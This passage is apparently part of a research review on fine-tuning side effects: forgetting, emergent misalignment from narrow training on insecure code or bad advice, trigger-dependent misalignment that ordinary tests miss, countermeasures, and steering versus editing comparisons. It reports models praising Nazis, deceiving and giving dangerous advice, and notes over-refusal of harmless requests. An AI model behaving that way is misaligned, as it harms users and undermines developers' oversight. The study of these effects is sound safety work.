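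Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it usually makes wrong answers less likely, as well as making right ones more likely. On the science questions, a version that learned only from the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as the full method. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting because it used *on-policy* data, meaning answers written by the model being trained.

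Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion in a parallel study of Llama and Qwen models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on an arithmetic puzzle, supervised training raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly improved scores on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty (strength 0.05) made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

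### When a model's own samples are not enough

The argument above suggests an easy method for language models, which is to collect correct answers from the original model once and use them for supervised training. Chen and colleagues tried this with five samples per prompt, and the models still forgot a lot. After training on MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence of 39.3 from the original and had lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, the KL divergence was 4.1 and the loss was 0.3 points.

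The training answers came from the correct distribution nearest to the original model, but the trained model ended up far from that distribution. Overfitting is a likely reason. A network can learn the proportions of ten possible labels, but a few long answers per prompt show only a tiny part of what the original model might have written, and training on them twice can teach the model their exact wording. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. Two Qwen models trained this way forgot at most slightly more than with reinforcement learning, and were at least about as accurate as with ordinary supervised training.

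Training on fresh samples also doesn't help if it pulls the model towards a distant target. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied *self-distillation*, in which the model writes an answer and a second copy, given extra information such as a solution, supplies target probabilities for every token. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, the self-distilled model scored 56% on competition mathematics, compared with 45% for a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. After all four stages, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34%, and its score on tool use was 10%, down from 49% before any training. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category.

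Wang and colleagues prove that the self-distillation target is generally further from the original model than it needs to be to reach the same success rate. A copy of the model that has been given a solution is more likely to use that solution's reasoning and formatting, even when other correct answers were more natural for the original model.

### Weaker correlations in other studies

Chen and colleagues tested KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting across 18 combinations of model, task and method. The correlation was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the higher KL divergence led to more forgetting in only two of the six.

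The divergences also don't seem comparable between tasks. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle gave Llama-3.2-1B a divergence of 70.6 and caused no forgetting, while supervised training on instructions gave it a divergence of 61.1 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 26.2 points.

Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the correlation for two models and two earlier skills. After training on the news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six runs and would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative ones don't show that the relationship reverses. Still, the results give little support to a general law. None of the runs used reinforcement learning, so they lacked the large difference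 between training methods that produces much of the pattern in the other studies.

### Severe forgetting under reinforcement learning

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the tasks in earlier studies were too familiar to the models. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B, measured on each task right after training on it and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a newer relative of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

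| Method | Right after each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Performance fell by 11 points with GRPO and 14 with GSPO, compared with 22 for supervised training. This is consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it contradicts the stronger claim that the forgetting is negligible. Luo and colleagues also say RL's Razor credits GRPO's KL penalty, although its main experiments didn't use one.

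Training on a single task can also do severe damage that doesn't show in an average score. When Kumar and colleagues trained similar models on one of Luo and colleagues' tasks at a time, scores on a counting benchmark fell by up to 67%, but scores on mathematics and reasoning rose, so the average barely changed. In a version of the digits-and-clothing test, reinforcement learning cut their network's accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%.

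Their network had trained only on clothing before the test, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' had also trained on digits. That may matter a great deal, because a model that learns from its own samples stays close to the original only if a good solution is nearby. By the formula above, even the nearest fully correct model is log(1/p(S)) away from the original. That distance is 0.69 if the original model succeeds half the time and 4.6 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the new behaviour moved further from anything the model already did.

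### Which prompts the KL divergence covers

Luo and colleagues argue that the relevant KL divergence is the one on the old tasks. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and answers have at most H tokens, they prove that

> change in average old-task reward ≤ √(½ H K),

where K is the average KL divergence per token on old-task answers written by the old model. This is a limit on forgetting, not a prediction of it. With 200-token answers, guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points requires K to be 0.0001 or less, and at 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

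KL divergence on the new task can serve as a proxy for KL divergence on the old ones only if the two rise together. Suppose, as in the earlier example with two collections of texts, that a weight change d produces a KL divergence of ½d′Gd on each task, where G is diag(1, 9) on the new task and diag(9, 1) on the old one.

| Weight change | KL on the new task | KL on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
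| (0, ⅓) | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Both changes look identical on the new task, but one disturbs the old task 81 times as much. If every run moves the weights in roughly the same direction, the ratio between the two divergences stays constant and new-task KL predicts forgetting well. That is plausible when hundreds of runs train on the same digits and are tested on the same pictures of clothing. Pooling different tasks mixes different ratios, which would weaken the correlation, as it did for Chen and colleagues. So the studies mostly measure different things, but their conclusions also differ on how general the relationship is. New-task KL is a useful warning of forgetting when comparing runs on one task, but it is a poor guide across tasks.

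*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), helps explain why reinforcement learning protects old behaviour in some settings and not in others. Their theoretical model shows its old behaviour with probability β and the new behaviour otherwise. In the simplest case, where the two never produce the same output, supervised training on new examples alone minimises

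> log( 1 / (1 − β) ) + the error in imitating the new behaviour.

The first term is smallest at β = 0, so the old behaviour disappears even if the model had learned it perfectly. When reinforcement learning uses a target that keeps a share α of the old behaviour, the loss is smallest at β = α.

Here, only the target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour. Supervised training also keeps that behaviour, at β = λ, if a share λ of its examples shows it. In practice, a KL penalty can add the original model's behaviour to the target, but only on prompts where the software computes the penalty. In Luo and colleagues' sequence of tasks, the reward and the penalty covered only the current task, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model retains the earlier ones.

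Even with the right target, training can miss old behaviour that has become rare. If the model shows it 1% of the time, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no example of it. Adding some old examples to each batch, with suitable weights, avoids this without changing the target.

CPO tries to preserve performance on earlier tasks without storing their data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO's. The total size of a weight change may predict forgetting poorly, but limiting how much the right weights change can still prevent much of it.

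Kumar and colleagues instead penalise changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens. The penalty depends on the distance between the average token vectors before and after training, so moving probability between tokens with similar vectors adds little to the penalty. In all nine combinations of task and model size, this kept the largest drop on any benchmark below 10%, while every other method they tested lost at least 36% on some benchmark. With enough sequences, random tokens worked at least as well as a curated set of real examples. However, their theory predicts that protecting abilities closely related to the new task requires examples of the old behaviour.

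## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also give a model bad behaviour that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. In the usual test, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

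The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that supplying insecure code implies malice when the user is unsuspecting, but not when a teacher has asked for it.

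### From insecure code to bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning on insecure code did. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect.

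Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model. Training on a model's own samples, as reinforcement learning does, often reduces forgetting, but it did not prevent the misalignment.

The weight change can be very small. Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, induced emergent misalignment with a rank-one change to a single weight matrix, the same form of update that ROME makes. In models with as few as 14 billion parameters, up to 40% of answers were misaligned while 99% were coherent. A later replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across models and subjects.

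Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also produce misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements of unpopular artistic taste, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to the test questions were misaligned. The figure was 4.5% after training on harmless answers about bodily functions.

### Why the broad solution is the smaller change

If the training data contain only medical questions, a model that gives bad advice on every subject fits them as well as one that gives bad advice only on medicine. The smallest-change formula shows how training can favour the broad solution. Suppose raising weight g by one unit raises the tendency to give bad advice by 1 on every subject, and raising weight s by one unit raises it by 0.5 on medicine alone. Training has to raise the medical tendency by 1, so g + 0.5s = 1.

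| Solution | Change in (g, s) | Euclidean length | Effect on medicine | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves from the original weights along (1, 0.5) to the nearest solution, which transfers 80% of the effect to every other subject.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on other subjects close to the original ones. They then compared the two solutions for efficiency (how large a weight change each one needs) and stability under noise. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the broad solution needed a smaller change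 and was more stable. With the narrow solution, a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread. The toy model behaves the same way. From (0, 2), gradient descent again moves along (1, 0.5), so raising the medical tendency by one more unit raises it by 0.8 everywhere else.

In the example, the shared weight has a larger effect per unit than s. If s had an effect of 2 per unit instead of 0.5, the shortest solution would be (0.2, 0.4), and only a fifth of the effect would spread. How far the effect of narrow fine-tuning spreads therefore depends on what the model already shares between subjects.

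### One shared direction or several

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, few of which are active at once, to look for something the misaligned models shared. One direction was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

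Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The resulting differences in activations had similar directions across four unrelated topics. Adding these directions to the model's activations made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, while adding random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

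Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that one direction explains every case. They compared the directions along which different datasets had misaligned the same Olmo model. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

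Researchers argue that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts, using the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They calculated this correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts single answers less well. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as a Python function, also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

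These findings are compatible if a model has several directions that each cover many subjects, and the training data determine which of them fine-tuning strengthens. A broad solution would then still be easier to learn than a narrow one.

### Training dynamics, the prior model and the data

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different training schedule could lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Models that learned the bad advice better, as measured by training loss, were mostly also more misaligned elsewhere. On the largest sets of test questions, no run beat another by more than about four points out of 100 on alignment while also having a lower training loss. The schedules they tried may all have led to much the same solution.

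If the pre-trained model gave more harmful answers to a question before any instruction training, the fine-tuned model tended to do so too, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. Activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores.

To see how far the changes carried over from training prompts to test prompts, they recorded the shift in activations that fine-tuning caused on each. They then reconstructed the shift on every test prompt from the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

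The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two shifted. At layer 32, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. These results come from three combinations of Qwen models and data. There was no harmless fine-tuning for comparison, so part of the shared shift could be a change in style unrelated to harm.

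### Countermeasures during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several countermeasures while training Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The first three columns are averages over these four datasets. A good method scores low in the first two columns and high in the third, since the model should still be able to learn the narrow behaviour. The last column is accuracy on a separate, harmless task with swapped arithmetic symbols.

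| Countermeasure | Misaligned on other subjects | Incoherent on other subjects | Bad answers on the training subject | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Penalty on squared activation change | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Steering towards "evil" while training | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| "Evil" system prompt while training | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
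| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

**KL penalties.** Unlike the KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used, this one covers the training examples themselves, so it limits what the model learns from them as well as how far that learning spreads. It stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to teach models one trait that carries over to new subjects, such as answering in French, without teaching them another, such as misalignment. Across nine such tests, a KL penalty applied to neutral text instead did worst overall, because it doesn't distinguish between wanted and unwanted changes.

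The penalty on squared activation change had almost no effect, at least at the strength tested. Here too, Euclidean distance was a poor guide to behaviour.

**Mixing in ordinary data.** Mixing in selected data gave the best overall result in the table. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers that were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned one, then removed refusals. The method adds 5% to the training data and requires scoring every candidate answer once with the aligned model and once with each misaligned one.

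**Steering during training**, which Tang and colleagues used to keep models from learning to hallucinate, failed under reinforcement learning on mathematics. Accuracy was 66% before training. It rose to 91% after training without the "evil" vector, but fell to 38% with the vector at full strength.

Steering a model away from an unwanted trait can strengthen that trait. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a seven-billion-parameter model, in which subtracting the harmful direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training adjusted the weights to compensate for the subtraction. Each condition was run only once.

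**Removing a concept direction.** Nadaf instead removed the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout training, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, removing the reckless-speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice on the training subject, so it did not produce a model that gives bad advice only on that subject. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had almost no effect (26.6%, compared with 26.7%).

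Such protection may also be temporary. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaves it out after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that this greatly reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment from three datasets, while the narrow behaviours remained. For the dataset of flawed code, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw had no such effect. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers unsurprising, so training on them does less to change how the model behaves without it.

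The method adds almost no overhead, but in the table it reduced misalignment much less than the KL penalty, steering or ordinary data did. Kaczér and colleagues got better results with a larger model. Riché and colleagues cite a reduction of 75% to 90% when Anthropic used such prompts in production reinforcement learning. In their own tests, the prompts worked poorly for traits that the original model refused to show or could not produce on request.

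### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Several of these results look worse when the test prompts resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. Without a cue resembling the code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

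A cue can also trigger misalignment in models trained with inoculation prompts. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another test, the model learned to answer trivia questions falsely under a prompt that described this behaviour. When given that prompt again after training, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

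One of the original controls, fine-tuning on "educational" insecure code, also turned out to produce some misaligned answers. When the questions had a classroom framing like the one in the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned for GPT-4.1 models and 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These interventions narrow the change in a sense. But the remaining misalignment appears on prompts that resemble the training prompts in form rather than subject, so a developer who tests only ordinary questions won't find it.

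Training on good data afterwards leaves less misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on 10,000 harmless conversations, the Python cue still raised the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, but only to 0.41%.

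### How large the effect is now

Some of the disagreement over the size of the effect comes from how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judge models and different treatment of scores exactly at the threshold, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Small differences between studies therefore mean little. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the educational control produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, which was no better than the 1.8% to 5.2% from the insecure code.

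Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, excluding any item on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate changes from r to r′, they report (r′ − r)/(1 − r), the share of the possible increase that occurred. The table shows averages over the datasets.

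| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Matched training on good answers had almost no effect. The two newest models, at the bottom, changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models resist emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which reached the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, so the method may have had less influence on that model. Gemma-4's average is low despite a large rise in deception. Each combination had only one training run.

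The original eight questions track the overall size of the change fairly well (rank correlation 0.84), but they can miss changes in particular behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the broader test. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none, but it raised deception by 0.31.

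## Steering, editing and fine-tuning tested on the same task

Most tests compare methods of the same kind, such as two steering methods. But a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests more often could steer it, edit its weights, fine-tune it or write a better prompt. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers rarely compare steering with fine-tuning.

### What a fair comparison needs

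Stronger interventions usually do more damage, so a fair comparison tests methods at equal success on the target. It also requires similar effort in tuning each method's strength and the same tests of untargeted behaviour for all methods. The figures in this table are invented.

| Method | Setting | Target success | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Default | 60% | 2 points |
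| A | Stronger | 90% | 9 points |
| B | Weaker | 60% | 1 point |
| B | Default | 90% | 5 points |

At equal success, B does less damage than A, whether the developer needs 60% or 90%. A looks safer at the default settings because it loses 2 points there and B loses 5. With real methods, the one that does less damage at 60% can do more at 90%, so the better choice can depend on how much success the developer needs.

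Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting at equal levels of skill. The FishBack tests were also matched for success, but only by leaving out failures. Pope and colleagues audited interventions that had different targets, so their counts can't be used to rank the methods.

### Editing facts by moving activations

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) edits facts without changing any weights. For each new fact, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is". *SAKE* runs each paraphrase through the model being edited twice, once with the old answer and once with an instruction to give the new one, and records the last activation. It then computes the same transport map as MiMiC, which matches the means and covariances of the two sets of activations.

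For each new prompt, the software measures how far the prompt is from the centre of the paraphrases and applies the map only if that distance is below a threshold. The table shows results for 2,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.6% | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 60.0% | 36.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
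| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0% | 68.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 74.4% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | SAKE | 97.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |

SAKE does best on paraphrases, but on Llama it preserves fewer unrelated facts than ROME. A stricter threshold would preserve more of those facts but miss more paraphrases. The MEMIT rows aren't comparable with the others, because MEMIT made all its edits at once while the other methods started from a fresh model for each edit.

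SAKE also did better than ROME on implied facts. In Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, it got 44% of questions about the new object right on Llama, compared with 28% for ROME. On questions that reach the subject through another fact, SAKE scored 28% and ROME 8%. SAKE preserved more of the subject's other properties than ROME (57% against 30%), although a simple steering vector preserved 59%.

Part of this advantage may come from the data. SAKE learned from about 50 generated implications per fact on Llama, while ROME received only the edit. To check, Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT ten implications as additional edits, but the extra examples alone didn't make it good at editing implied facts. Its score on questions about the new object rose from 6% to 17%, while its score on other names for the subject fell from 42% to 8%.

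The form of the map matters too. Adding only the difference of means, the smallest shift, was not enough. With the same threshold, it carried the new fact to 41% of paraphrases on Llama, half as many as the full map.

The researchers also tried prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. SAKE kept the new answer in 92% to 99% of cases and ROME in 1% to 33%. Putting the fact in the prompt, which beat weight editing in earlier tests of implied facts, kept it in at most 4%. That prompt began with "Imagine that", which may have made the fact easier to abandon. None of these experiments measured general abilities such as arithmetic.

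### From a steering vector to a weight edit

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to decide which weights to change. They treat each feed-forward neuron and each attention head as a separate component, and compute the cosine between the steering vector and each component's average output.

If the cosine is close to zero, the component stays as it is. Otherwise the edit changes its output along the steering vector only, and changes it most on inputs where the component already writes strongly along that vector. Components that usually support the behaviour get stronger, and components that usually oppose it get weaker. The size of the edit grows with the distance between the cosine and a threshold:

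> strength = (|cosine| − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α)), with the sign of the cosine.

With the settings ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16. A component with a cosine of 0.10 is not edited, while a cosine of 0.20 gives an edit strength of 1 and a cosine of −0.30 gives −3.5. The formula comes from maximising total alignment with the steering vector minus a penalty on the size of the edits. The penalty does not account for how sensitive the model's predictions are to each edit.

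This test on Llama-2-7B-Chat used harmful requests disguised to get past refusals. The last column gives the average accuracy on school maths, programming and commonsense questions. ITI and AUSteer are steering methods that select individual parts of the network. The table shows both at the settings that gave the most refusals, and AUSteer also at a gentler setting.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on other tasks |
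|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| ITI, most refusals | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, most refusals | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| AUSteer, gentler | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

At nearly equal refusal rates, Steer2Edit kept far more accuracy than AUSteer. It still lost about a fifth of the original accuracy, and on the 70-billion-parameter version accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Sun and colleagues also tuned Steer2Edit more extensively, searching 125 combinations of settings before refining them, compared with 16 for ITI and 32 for AUSteer.

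On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary steering and Steer2Edit both lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 76.0%, but the steered model refused 85.4% of harmful requests and the edited one 98.2%. When both methods raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking questions from 60% to about 66%, the steered model refused 60.5% of harmful requests and the edited one 88.1%.

The side effects also depend on the source of the labels. An edit for truthfulness on Llama-3-8B raised the target score by 12.8 points and lowered accuracy elsewhere by 3.1 points. When a different language model labelled the same training answers, the target score rose by 10.3 points and accuracy elsewhere rose slightly.

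The study is a rare test of steering, knowledge editing and fine-tuning on the same tasks. Full fine-tuning produced more refusals but often made the models refuse harmless requests too. It shortened chains of reasoning about as well as steering did. Rank-one LoRA had little effect on any of the tasks.

These results don't show which family of methods is best. For the safety test, the fine-tuned models were trained only on refusals, with no KL penalty and no ordinary conversations to show them when to help. AlphaEdit, which was designed for editing facts, changed a single layer. Fine-tuning and AlphaEdit might both do much better with training data and settings suited to the task.

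### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the score 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

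The table shows scores for steering at layer 20 and for methods that don't depend on a layer. The last row is for the network Jin and colleagues trained to compute a separate shift for each token.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
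| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Jin and colleagues' network | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The difference-of-means scores are very low. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), unsteered models scored about 0.16 on 50 of these concepts, so the difference-of-means vector may have done almost nothing on the smaller Gemma model. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores of sparse autoencoders partly to poor concept labels, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

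LoReFT changes activations and does at least as well as LoRA, which changes weights, so the table doesn't show that fine-tuning beats steering. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that a trained shift scored close to rank-8 LoRA on all 500 concepts, once both learning rates were tuned. The strong methods seem to differ from the weak ones mostly in that they trained on example answers.

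Jin and colleagues' network also scored higher than prompting on concepts missing from its training data, 1.015 to 0.762 on the smaller model but only 1.113 to 1.091 on the larger one.

AxBench checks for only two side effects and sets no minimum for either. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* added a minimum rating for relevance and fluency. When that minimum was above 1.2 out of 2, scores dropped sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest effects. But at stricter levels, some methods had no setting that met the minimum for some concepts. Those concepts were left out of the average, which raised the apparent gains of two methods.

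Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, come closer to a fair comparison. They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and measured eleven side effects, including social bias, unnecessary refusals, and losses in knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. For every method with adjustable strength, they plotted average damage against the presence of the concept.

No steering method added more of the concept to the answers than prompting did without also causing more damage. That includes A-PSR, a trained method that varies steering strength by token and beats prompting on AxBench's own score. The next table shows some results for Gemma-2-2B, with each method at the strength that gave its best AxBench score. All changes are on the 0–2 scale.

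| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Jin and colleagues' network | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference of means is worse than prompting in every column. The other methods gain more of the concept than prompting does but lose more relevance, so this is not a comparison at equal concept gain. A prompt has no strength setting, and these tests don't measure how much damage a more forceful prompt would do if it reached a gain of 1.3.

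Jin and colleagues' network looks much weaker here than in their own tests, probably in part because of its training data. They trained it on 16,000 concepts, while Yang and colleagues used 500. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the network did better than prompting on new concepts only once it had been trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

The damage also depends on the language of the prompts. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods produced about as much of the concept as they did in English, but relevance fell further for 11 of 13 methods, so testing only in English would have underestimated the damage.

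*RealControlBench* (2026) covers more practical tasks, in five domains and on three models. No method was consistently best. Prompting shortened chains of reasoning the most on all three models. One steering method was better than prompting at recognising unsafe requests on two models, by 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points, but worse on the third.

### Comparisons on bias

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), a fairness study, compares its own method with prompting, fine-tuning, model editing, activation steering and neuron removal. Its tests include questions about gender, race and religion.

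*BiasFreeBench* (2025) compares fine-tuning with task vectors, which edit a model by adding or subtracting the weight change from an earlier training run. Task vectors reduced bias more than fine-tuning but also lowered the model's general abilities. Without a comparison at equal levels of bias, both effects could simply be due to a stronger edit.

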